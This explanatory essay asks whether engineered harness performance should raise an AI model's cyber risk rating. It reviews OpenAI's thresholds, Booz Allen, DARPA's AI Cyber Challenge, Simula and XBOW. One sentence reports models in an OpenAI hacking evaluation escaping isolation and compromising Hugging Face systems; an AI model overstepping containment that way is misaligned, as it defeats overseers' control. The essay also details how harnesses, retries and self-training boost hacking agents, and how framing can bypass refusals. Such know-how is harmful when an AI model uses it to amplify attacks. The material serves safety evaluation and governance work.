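# Whether engineered system performance should count toward a model's cyber risk rating

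## What a cyber risk rating is and what engineers add to a model

A cyber risk rating is a formal judgement of how dangerous an AI model's hacking ability would be in the hands of an attacker. The company that trains the model usually makes the judgement, and outside evaluators can make their own. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs, such as security during training, refusal of certain requests and limits on who may use it.

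Rating a model is difficult because its hacking ability depends partly on the software around it. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through a network intrusion unaided. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model extra software built for attacking, and that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. People disagree about whether such a result should raise the weaker model's rating.

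### How a model becomes a hacking agent

The model is the trained AI before anyone adds tools or supporting software. It takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot scan a network or run a program. For that it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback and instructions. Many engineers call this a scaffold. People use these terms loosely, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out.

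The model and harness work in a loop. An operator sets a goal, such as taking control of a particular server, and the harness passes it to the model along with a list of available tools. The model proposes a command, perhaps a scan to see which services the server runs. The harness runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to propose the next command. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The models in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) each controlled a real attacking machine in this way.

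An early mistake in such a loop can spoil every later step, so a harness that catches errors or keeps good notes can change the outcome without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and writing an exploit to making the lockpick. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a fully updated system is exposed.

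### Four levels of added engineering

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra computing power or further training to bring out what a model can do. It can take anywhere from almost no engineering to a year of specialist labour. This range can usefully be divided into four levels, though the borders between them are rough.

The lowest is plain prompting, which means one request, one answer and no tools. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, used it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* to test small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised as discoveries by its Claude Mythos Preview model. He extracted the one function that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, explained how network data reached it, and sent it to eight models. All eight spotted the flaw. Even here an expert had done part of the job, since finding the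 right function among thousands is a large share of the work.

The next level is the general-purpose agent, a model inside an ordinary harness that nobody designed for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's set-up. The team placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Mythos Preview in the coding tool Claude Code, and gave it a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to check the guess, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. The team also had the model rank files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs, pointed separate copies at different files, and asked a final copy whether each report was real and worth attention. A thousand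 runs against the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. An evaluation at roughly this level, with general-purpose tools and little tuning, is a plain test.

At the third level, engineers write a hacking harness that encodes knowledge of how security work proceeds. A capable team might build one in days. One open-source example is OpenHack, from the security company Hadrian. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a workflow that runs on top of a general coding harness and divides a code review into fixed stages, from reconnaissance through attack scenarios to sorting candidate findings. It saves the results of each stage in files and checks each of the model's answers before creating new work. Hadrian's chief executive says the team had worked on OpenHack "for some time", so it may have taken longer than days. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare advises against tying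 a harness to any single model in its guide, *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026).

The fourth level is the engineered system, a model plus a harness that specialists built and tuned for hacking tasks over weeks or months. AISLE had spent about a year building and running one when Fort wrote. He divides the work into scanning a large codebase for functions worth examining, detecting the flaw, separating real findings from false ones, and writing the patch. Building an exploit is a possible further task, and the one an attacker would care about. By April 2026 Fort counted more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities across over 30 software projects. The system draws on several models, including open-source models that AISLE trained further on its own expertise, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). A success at this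 level may therefore not be attributable to any single model as its developer released it.

### What OpenAI's High and Critical ratings decide

To rate a model's cyber risk, a developer first needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what resources, against what, and with what harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, advises companies to state these assumptions explicitly, including the attacker's skill. Most of the existing frameworks it surveyed focus on attackers with little skill. The frameworks generally set no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

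The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes an ability that triggers safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two thresholds for hacking, shortened here. "Hardened" means well defended.

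| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits for them, with no human intervention; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
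| Harm in view | A much larger volume of the attacks that already exist | Catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

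Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, and reserving the strongest abilities for trusted users. A misaligned model can take harmful actions nobody asked for even before release, so some protections have to be in place before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal hacking evaluation, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

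The 2025 framework left the safeguards for the Critical level to be specified later. OpenAI had to start specifying them when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level, and it has since rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the first measures: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that it is rewriting the framework, so the thresholds may change.

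Two phrases in the Critical threshold bear on engineered systems. The first is "tool-augmented model", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the threshold as what a model can do "with the right tools and access". A command line is a tool, and a harness that specialists refined for six months is arguably one too. The second is "without human intervention", which most naturally means that nobody steps in during the attack, so months of human work beforehand seem compatible with it. The threshold's wording therefore does not settle how much engineering to allow. OpenAI addresses that in a separate rule on elicitation, under which any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

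### Four things that people run together

People arguing about ratings often confuse what a model can do, what a system can do, how likely harm is, and how well safeguards work.

Testers see a model and a harness succeed or fail together, so they have to infer the model's share, usually by changing one part and keeping the other fixed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' published results are therefore hard to compare, because they equip their models differently for hacking tests.

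Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how one security testing company gets from a model's abilities to the harm it is likely to cause. Testers run the model many times on tasks of rising difficulty, plot the success rate at each level, and find the difficulty at which the rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. That gives a capability level, which becomes a risk level only when compared with a threat model, a list of the combinations of abilities that an attack requires. If the threat is a fully autonomous attack on a large corporate network, a model that can only write targeted phishing emails poses little risk, but the risk rises sharply if it also has a basic grasp of exploits and of moving from one machine to the next. The likelihood of harm also depends on the attackers and on uplift, which is how much more harm they can do with the model than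 with everything else available to them.

Safeguards need to be tested separately from capability. Irregular excludes jailbreaking, the practice of tricking a model past its refusals, from its method for measuring capability, and OpenAI writes separate Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. OpenAI found, for instance, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure how often the refusals hold, not what an attacker could do with Astra after getting past them. A better refusal rate would not lower Astra's rating, because the rating is based on capability and determines how good the safeguards have to be.

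The distinctions help separate two objections to counting an engineered system: that the engineers did the work, and that hardly anyone could build such a system. The first concerns the model's share of the result, and the second concerns likelihood. Either could be true while the other is false, and they require different evidence.

### The question and the two positions

Suppose a model stays below a threshold in a plain test but exceeds it inside an engineered system. Should the developer give the model the higher rating?

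Those who would not count engineered performance argue that the gain reflects the engineers' work. Fort writes that "the moat is the system, not the model", and argues that much of the value lies in the security expertise built into the harness about where to look, how to check a finding, and which results to discard. He was writing about the market for defensive tools, in which his company competes, and did not discuss ratings. Applied to ratings, his argument would mean that a score from an engineered system measures the skill of whoever built it. The same system might also lift many other models over the same threshold, including older ones already in wide use. If ratings rose with each improvement in harnesses, they would no longer help anyone tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

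People who think engineered performance should count argue that a state attacker, meaning a hacking group that a government runs or backs, has the expert staff, money and time to improve on a general-purpose agent, and would use a better harness if it could. A rating meant to cover such attackers must therefore assume that they would build the system, regardless of how much of the result is due to the model or to the engineers. Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence to governments, takes a similar view in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It argues that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk" and that the unit to assess is increasingly the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy.

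### What hangs on the answer

If the rating is too low, a model that belongs at High could reach the public without the misuse protections that High requires, and attackers with a good harness would meet fewer refusals and less monitoring. A model that belongs at Critical could spend months in training and internal use under security controls meant for a weaker model.

A rating that is too high also has drawbacks, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of their size. After the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that many research tasks stayed on hold for longer, and that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing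 as the work it monitored. It is unclear how much of this was due to the rating, since the incident alone would have prompted some of it.

Restrictions on a model also burden its users. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it opened advanced security work to a small group of testers first. Such limits affect defenders most, because they rely on much the same knowledge and techniques as attackers, a difficulty that OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find several flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. When a developer holds back a model for longer than its danger warrants, flaws like this one stay unfixed in the meantime.

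## How much engineering changes what a model can do

The gap in dispute is the difference between how often a model succeeds in a plain test and how often it succeeds inside an engineered system. Let S(m, h, c, T) stand for the share of tasks T that model m solves in harness h with computing budget c. Then

gap = S(m, engineered harness, c, T) − S(m, plain harness, c, T)

This is a same-model comparison because only the harness differs between the two terms. Published figures rarely isolate the harness this way. The engineered system often also got more attempts, more computing or different targets, which explain part of the gap. A gain can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is reported in percentage points or relative terms. A rise from 58% to 81% is 23 percentage points but a relative gain of 40%, and a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score of a model that still fails nearly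 every task.

### Small effort: eight hours on one chip

The cheapest improvements require no security expertise. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, for less than $36. They ruled out expert advice and help from stronger models, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and the feedback it got from its tasks. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, inside an existing harness for capture-the-flag puzzles. In these puzzles, the player gets a description and some files and must recover a hidden string, the flag.

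Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is usually obvious, whether it means finding the correct flag in a capture-the-flag exercise or getting into a real database. An agent can therefore try many things and know at once which worked.

Wei and colleagues tested five ways an attacker could try to improve an agent's performance. During an attack, the attacker can restart the agent from scratch and hope for a better run, allow it more turns within one run, or have the model read its last failed attempt and write itself a short list of what to stop doing and what to try next. The researchers call this third method iterative prompt refinement. The other two methods use practice tasks before an attack. In self-training, the attacker collects the agent's own successful runs and trains the model further on them. The researchers used only 33 such runs. The attacker can also have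 the model rewrite the part of the harness that controls each step, test the new versions on the practice tasks, and keep the best.

To score repeated attempts, the researchers ran each task n = 12 times, counted the c successes, and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from those twelve would succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task that the agent solved in 3 of 12 runs scores 25% for one attempt and 84% for five.

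The main result comes from 36 test tasks in InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a contest for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. Within the eight-hour budget, prompt refinement raised the score the most, by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%.

Most of that gain seems to come from having more attempts, and restarting an agent takes hardly any engineering. According to the failure counts Wei and colleagues published, an agent that simply started over, up to ten times, left 7.0 of the 36 tasks unsolved on average. An agent that rewrote its instructions between attempts did slightly better, leaving 6.7 unsolved.

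Restarting also doesn't help against a target that keeps track of failed attempts. A login page that locks the account after several failures gives the attacker one real chance, so any improvement has to come beforehand or within a single run. Improvements of this kind were smaller. Rewriting the harness cut the average number of tasks failed in a single attempt from 16.2 to 13.2 out of 36. Extra turns stopped helping at about 40, partly because the agent got stuck. In one run with a limit of 60 turns, it repeated the same output from the fifth turn to the end. The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the further-trained model beat the original on the test tasks, but by their failure counts it did no better in single attempts (16.8 failures, against 16.2 for the original).

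The researchers measured the fixed-budget gain only on InterCode CTF. On two harder benchmarks, they varied only the number of attempts and the number of turns. They report that increasing either one raised scores, with diminishing returns, but their failure counts imply that the agent solved very little in any single attempt, however many turns it had.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved per attempt, 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
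|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (high-school contest) | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| Cybench (four hacking contests) | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| NYU CTF (university contest) | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

So extra turns, at least, helped most where the model could already solve about half the tasks. A real attacker could do more than the researchers allowed, for example by giving the model a web browser or having a person read the failed runs and correct the instructions. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that a developer also gives attackers more options when it lets customers train its model further or query it repeatedly.

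### Moderate effort: Booz Allen's attack harness

Booz Allen claims that a harness lifted a weak model to the level of the strongest. That would be a much larger effect, but the published evidence for it is much thinner. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores. The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The test programs are a small one with a planted flaw and a large library in real use with a genuine, previously unseen flaw. The kill chain score measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion into a defended corporate network, from scanning it to taking administrator control. The model is tested both with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen awarded points based on the network's logs, not on the model's account of what it had done.

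Claude Mythos scored 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for the kill chain, which gives an index of 80. When given a stolen login, it took administrator control in every attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0 and 27 on the same measures, for an index of 13, and got no further than initial access. Seven of the other 17 models also scored 0 for vulnerability research.

All these scores are for models working without a harness. For the test with a harness, Booz Allen reports only that "Claude Sonnet" "rivaled" Mythos. It does not give a score, the number of runs or the version of Sonnet, which The Next Web took to be Sonnet 5, and it describes the harness only in general remarks about tools, memory and feedback. The firm calls the software that helped its weaker models "relatively simple", so building it may have taken days or less, but outsiders cannot check this.

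It is also unclear which of Mythos's results Sonnet matched. Booz Allen discusses models that stalled just short of taking over the network, which suggests that Sonnet matched the kill chain result. If a harness raised Sonnet 5's kill chain score from 27 to 86 and left its vulnerability score at zero, Sonnet's index would be 43, fourth in the original ranking and far below Mythos.

The difference matters for ratings because one of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level involves finding and exploiting zero-days. Only Anthropic's frontier models identified the genuine flaw in the large library, and only Mythos analyzed it well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen does not claim that a harness changed this.

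The test could have overstated the harness's effect in two ways. First, the unaided models issued commands one at a time without a set of tools to choose from. An ordinary coding agent provides more help than that, so a general-purpose harness might have closed part of the gap. Second, refusals could have lowered Sonnet's unaided score. Booz Allen warns that a model may refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out when given hacking tools or a different framing. If that happened here, the harness got Sonnet past a safeguard and may have added little skill.

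The firm also had a commercial interest, since The Next Web notes that it launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index. When Booz Allen (2026) extended the ranking to 30 models in October, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, it again tested them without a harness and published no harnessed result. The firm's finding suggests that modest engineering can help a weak model complete an intrusion, but it does not measure how much difference the engineering makes.

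### Large effort: the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 that produced some of the best-documented engineered systems. Teams built software that finds and patches flaws in open-source programs without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from a semifinal in August 2024. DARPA then gave those seven another year to improve their systems (DARPA, 2024).

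In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which members of the winning team and the organisers helped write, reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on access to models. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the software, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

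All seven systems relied on fuzzing, a technique decades older than these models. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of altered inputs and detects crashes. Several teams added static analysis, which examines code without running it, and debuggers, which show what a program is doing at a given moment. The winner, Team Atlanta, also used concolic execution, which computes inputs that make a program follow a chosen path.

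Most systems used models alongside these tools to write short scripts that produced promising inputs for the fuzzer. Several also used models to pick out suspicious code and build inputs to trigger a suspected flaw. Every team used models to write patches.

The teams differed in how much they left to models. Theori let models run most of the process. Trail of Bits used mid-priced models because its engineers had already broken the problem into small, well-defined steps. The team 42-b3yond-6ug left the search for flaws mainly to fuzzing and used models for supporting tasks such as suggesting inputs. Shellphish built 53 components and its own software to coordinate them. Most of the money went to conventional computing. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts spending on models at $82,000 of the $359,000 total.

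Together the systems found 54 of the organisers' 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Each successful task cost about $152 on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

The competing systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. This increase does not isolate the effect of a year of engineering, because commercial models also improved during that time, and the organisers changed the tasks and rules and gave each team roughly ten times as much credit to spend on models.

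An ablation would separate these effects by removing one component, such as the model, and measuring how much worse the system does. Zhang and colleagues considered this too expensive for seven large and very different systems, so they ran simple tools on the same 63 flaws and compared the results.

Fuzzing alone, with no model, found 34 of the 63 flaws. It did well on C programs (30 of 40) and badly on Java (4 of 23). Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the models, with good reason, since three of those systems added little besides model components to basic fuzzing. Many of the extra flaws took inputs to trigger that random changes almost never produce, such as a correctly structured PDF file or text in a particular encoding. But 15 of the 22 flaws that the systems found and fuzzing missed were in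 recently changed code. The systems had information about which lines had changed, so they had far less code to search than an attacker facing a whole program.

Zhang and colleagues tested patching by giving the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw, along with the crash report, and asking for a fix. It correctly patched 33 flaws for about $120 in model fees. A minimal patching agent correctly patched 31, and together the two agents patched 36 distinct flaws.

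The seven finalists' combined total of 43 is not much higher. They patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent fixed, but missed nine that at least one simple agent did fix. The comparison favours the simple agents because the finalists had to find each flaw before patching it and handle dozens of tasks at once. But pooling the results of seven systems favours the finalists.

Engineering made a clearer difference to reliability. Among the simple agents, experts judged 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the minimal agent's to be wrong even though they passed every automatic check, compared with 16% and 21% for the top two finishers. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, rerun the fuzzer on the repaired program, or have a model review its own failures.

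Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in the contest's scores to whether the systems kept running. One target, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled the systems that finished second and third. Another system stopped for good when its scheduling machine ran out of memory. They conclude that basic fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have reached the top three if they had run reliably for the whole final.

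Some of the engineers' contribution was ordinary systems work, which an attacker running a long campaign would also need, so an engineered system's score does not necessarily reflect only hacking expertise built into the harness. The contest is weaker evidence about attacks themselves, because the systems only had to trigger a fault in a program. An attacker must still turn that fault into a working exploit, which DARPA did not test.

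### Why the gap is hard to isolate

Giving a harness extra attempts is the easiest way to inflate its apparent effect. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and the model completed all 32 steps in three of the runs. At that rate, five independent attempts would produce at least one full success about 83% of the time. A tester who ran a plain agent once and an engineered system five times could therefore report a large gain even if the two harnesses were equally good.

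Running time raises a harder problem. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran GPT-5 in several harnesses, including its own, ARTEMIS. It ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours and counted only the first ten. The other harnesses finished earlier because they could not keep going that long. One purpose of a harness is to keep a model usefully at work for that many hours. A test that cut every run to the length of the shortest would hide this ability, though the difference in running time could also count as an unequal budget.

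Some studies hold more variables fixed. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes a test on 33 Cybench tasks that used one model and gave each harness the same budget per task. The best single harness solved 15 tasks, four harnesses solved 17 between them, and a version in which different harnesses shared their findings solved 19. The gain from 15 to 19 is about 12 percentage points, much less than Booz Allen's account suggests, but these harnesses were ready-made and nobody had spent months tuning them. Pooling harnesses also gives the model more than one try at each task.

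*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five models, using tasks unrelated to hacking, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The experiment was fairly careful, but the baseline harness had somewhat different tools from the other two, and the 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the figure to 14.

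Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but the results did not support this. Coding benchmarks give the prediction some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range may be weak evidence, because it combines two versions of the model and because scores in the seventies have less room to rise.

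The survey also finds that more complicated harnesses are not reliably better. A deliberately minimal harness came within a point of the best result for Opus. A developer therefore cannot estimate how much a state attacker's harness would add just by guessing how long the attacker would work on it.

A direct measurement would have engineers spend six months improving the harness around one model. Testers would run the model in that harness on tasks the engineers had never seen, after a day, a week, a month and six months, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing each time. None of these studies did that. Wei and colleagues came closest, because they kept practice and test tasks separate and tracked how much computing each improvement took. But they stopped at eight hours of computing and did not bring in experts.

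How much the missing controls matter depends on whether the goal is to credit the engineering or to rate the risk. If extra attempts explain most of a gain, the engineering deserves less credit, but the danger may be just as great, because an attacker can also pay for extra attempts wherever the target allows them. Easy test targets are a more serious problem for a rating, because a gain on high-school puzzles, or on code whose recent changes are already marked, may shrink or disappear against the hardened systems that the High and Critical thresholds describe.

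## How much of the result belongs to the model

A model can score higher in an engineered system than in a plain test either because the engineers added an ability it lacked or because they removed obstacles to using one it already had. People who want to exclude engineered performance from a model's rating generally assume that the engineers added the ability.

### The argument for crediting the engineers

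Their case rests on three premises:

1. The model reaches the higher performance only after experts have worked on its harness for a long time.
2. Performance that depends on the experts' work is the experts' achievement.
3. A model's rating should record only what the model contributes.

If all three are true, the extra performance should not raise the rating.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since no single source makes all of it. The idea that the engineers deserve most of the credit comes from Fort, who did not apply it to ratings. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, where they argue that an evaluation that combines a model with a harness and reports one number does not measure the model. But they also want evaluators to assess whole systems, and they consider restrictions on model access necessary but not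 sufficient.

Long expert work accounts for only part of the gap. AISLE spent about a year on its system, but Wei and colleagues got a large gain on easy puzzles with eight hours of computing and no experts.

The claim that a system's success depends on its harness is easier to defend than the claim that the engineers therefore deserve all the credit. A system may fail without its harness and also fail without its model, in which case the same reasoning would give the model all the credit too.

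The last premise is reasonable if "contributes" means "contributes to the danger", because a rating exists to guide safeguards. But a model's contribution to the danger may differ from its share of the credit for the result, and both are hard to measure.

### A tiny model in a handmade pipeline

The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian research organisation Simula. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine different kinds of flaw in it, including a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and a password left in the code. They also included safe uses of functions that are often dangerous, to mislead any tool that only looked for suspicious words.

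The model had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop and a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Several copies worked as a team, each with its own role. In the first phase, fixed text patterns picked out suspect lines of source code, the model flagged lines as flawed, and other software converted the matches into standard flaw categories. In the second phase, a fuzzer ran the program on inputs the researchers had written by hand and on variations the model produced, while a separate tool caught memory errors. With seven copies of the model, this pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

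The researchers then switched off the text patterns, the handwritten inputs and the software that assigned categories, so the model had to write its own inputs. It got credit for a flaw only if it cited the right line or if one of its inputs crashed the program. It cited six lines. Two of them held planted flaws, and it named the right category for one. None of its inputs caused a crash, and some contained placeholder text or commands that broke off halfway.

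Riegler and colleagues emphasise the contrast between nine flaws and zero, which somewhat overstates the difference. The zero counts only crashes. The nine include flaws that the pipeline found by reading the code, and some of these, such as a password in the source code, cannot cause a crash. The like-for-like figures are nine and two.

The model contributed very little even to the full pipeline. Text patterns and handwritten inputs account for seven of the nine flaws. A search for a particular kind of multiplication found the eighth, an integer overflow, and a text search found the ninth, a password. The model also cited the line with the password, but the search had already found it. By this breakdown, the pipeline would probably have found all nine flaws without the model, although Riegler and colleagues don't report running it that way.

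Conventional tools therefore clearly produced the result, even though the system carries a model's name. The experiment is poor evidence that a harness can make a weak model strong, because this model did almost nothing in either version.

Riegler and colleagues are frank about other limits:

- They tested one small artificial program and tuned the pipeline against the same nine flaws through five versions, so it might do much worse elsewhere.
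- An early version scored 100% because part of it read the flaw categories out of comments in the code.
- Results vary a great deal between runs. The same set-up may identify none of the flaws by citation in one run and four in another.
- They did not vary the size of the model, so they cannot say whether a larger one would have found the flaws unaided, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models.

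One reply to the worry about tuning is that work on the pipeline could not have changed the model's score without the pipeline. That is correct, but it applies only to the low score. The score of nine with the pipeline still reflects months of fitting the pipeline to its target.

For stronger models, they cite a comparison that ran the same model in different harnesses on 89 general command-line tasks. The pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness, so a harness can matter a lot to a capable model too. But that range does not show whether the better harnesses did the work themselves or enabled the model to do it.

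### If every system counted in full

If evaluators gave a model full credit for anything that a system containing it achieved, the 1.2-billion-parameter model would get a perfect score on the Simula program, and no frontier model could do better. In the extreme case, a harness could contain a finished exploit that the model only had to start, and any model able to type one command would look like an expert attacker.

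AISLE has supplied a more realistic example. After Fort reported that small models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had publicised, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected that those models had been given a lot of help, including a description of the flaw and hints about what kind of bug to look for. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a follow-up in which a simple scanner went through an entire codebase without being told where to look. The scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters (the ones in use at any given step). If the models got full credit for that detection, they would match Mythos Preview on one of its best-known finds. But an attacker would still have to write the exploit, and the scanner would be less useful than the detection alone suggests if it also raised many false alarms.

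If evaluators gave models full credit for every system's performance, nearly every model would get a high rating, and nobody could use ratings to tell models apart. This is a good reason to reject that rule, but evaluators can give partial credit instead. They can remove the model from a system, or replace it with an older one, and measure how much worse the system performs. The Simula pipeline would perform almost as well. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge would probably perform much worse, because they found many flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

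This comparison matters because most safeguards that follow from a rating work by keeping a model's abilities away from attackers. If the system performs equally well without the model, withholding the model does not protect anyone from attacks that use the system.

A small model could do essential work in a dangerous system. It would then deserve a high rating, as would any similar model that could replace it. The ratings would be less useful for ranking models, but they would be accurate, and the earlier, lower ratings would have been wrong.

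### GPT-5 in an unchanged harness

A same-harness comparison keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find a client's weaknesses), published one shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes how the company came to rate GPT-5 below High. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness that let it run commands. It made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles, from which OpenAI calculated how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. It also made 30 attempts at each of five simulated network attacks. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well on the puzzles as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. Like o3, it completed none of the network attacks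 without hints.

Irregular, an outside tester then named Pattern Labs, saw more progress. In its tests GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The challenges it solved included several that o3 had failed. Irregular still concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* adds that the model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, either because it doubted the approach would work or because it tried simpler ideas instead.

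XBOW's harness gives a model more support than either test did. Security and AI specialists designed tools that models find easy to use. Separate agents look for different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator assigns their tasks and keeps track of what they have learned about the target. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report what happened when the company put GPT-5 in place of its best previous engine, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. In the notation introduced earlier, with h for XBOW's harness:

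S(GPT-5, h, c, T) − S(Sonnet and Gemini, h, c, T) = 79% − 55% = 24 percentage points

Both scores were achieved with the engineers' harness, so the harness cannot explain the 24-point difference between them. That difference is due to the change of model, even though neither score would have been possible without the harness.

Other measurements also improved with GPT-5. In a single run on live targets, the system with GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the older version had found, while the older version found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. The median number of steps needed to build an exploit fell from 24 to 17. XBOW also used GPT-5 to repeat a public demonstration in which its agent attacked real companies' systems, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The "doubling" in the title refers to results like this one, not to the benchmark.

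XBOW's experience with other models also suggests that only some models can make use of a good harness. Early reasoning models made its system worse. DeepSeek's R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending a request to the website it was supposed to attack, then wrote an elaborate script in which every address was wrong. XBOW got little benefit from o3. GPT-5 had access to the same kind of expert support as these models, and De Moor and Ziegler think it did better partly because it could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a target and prepared the next step at the same time.

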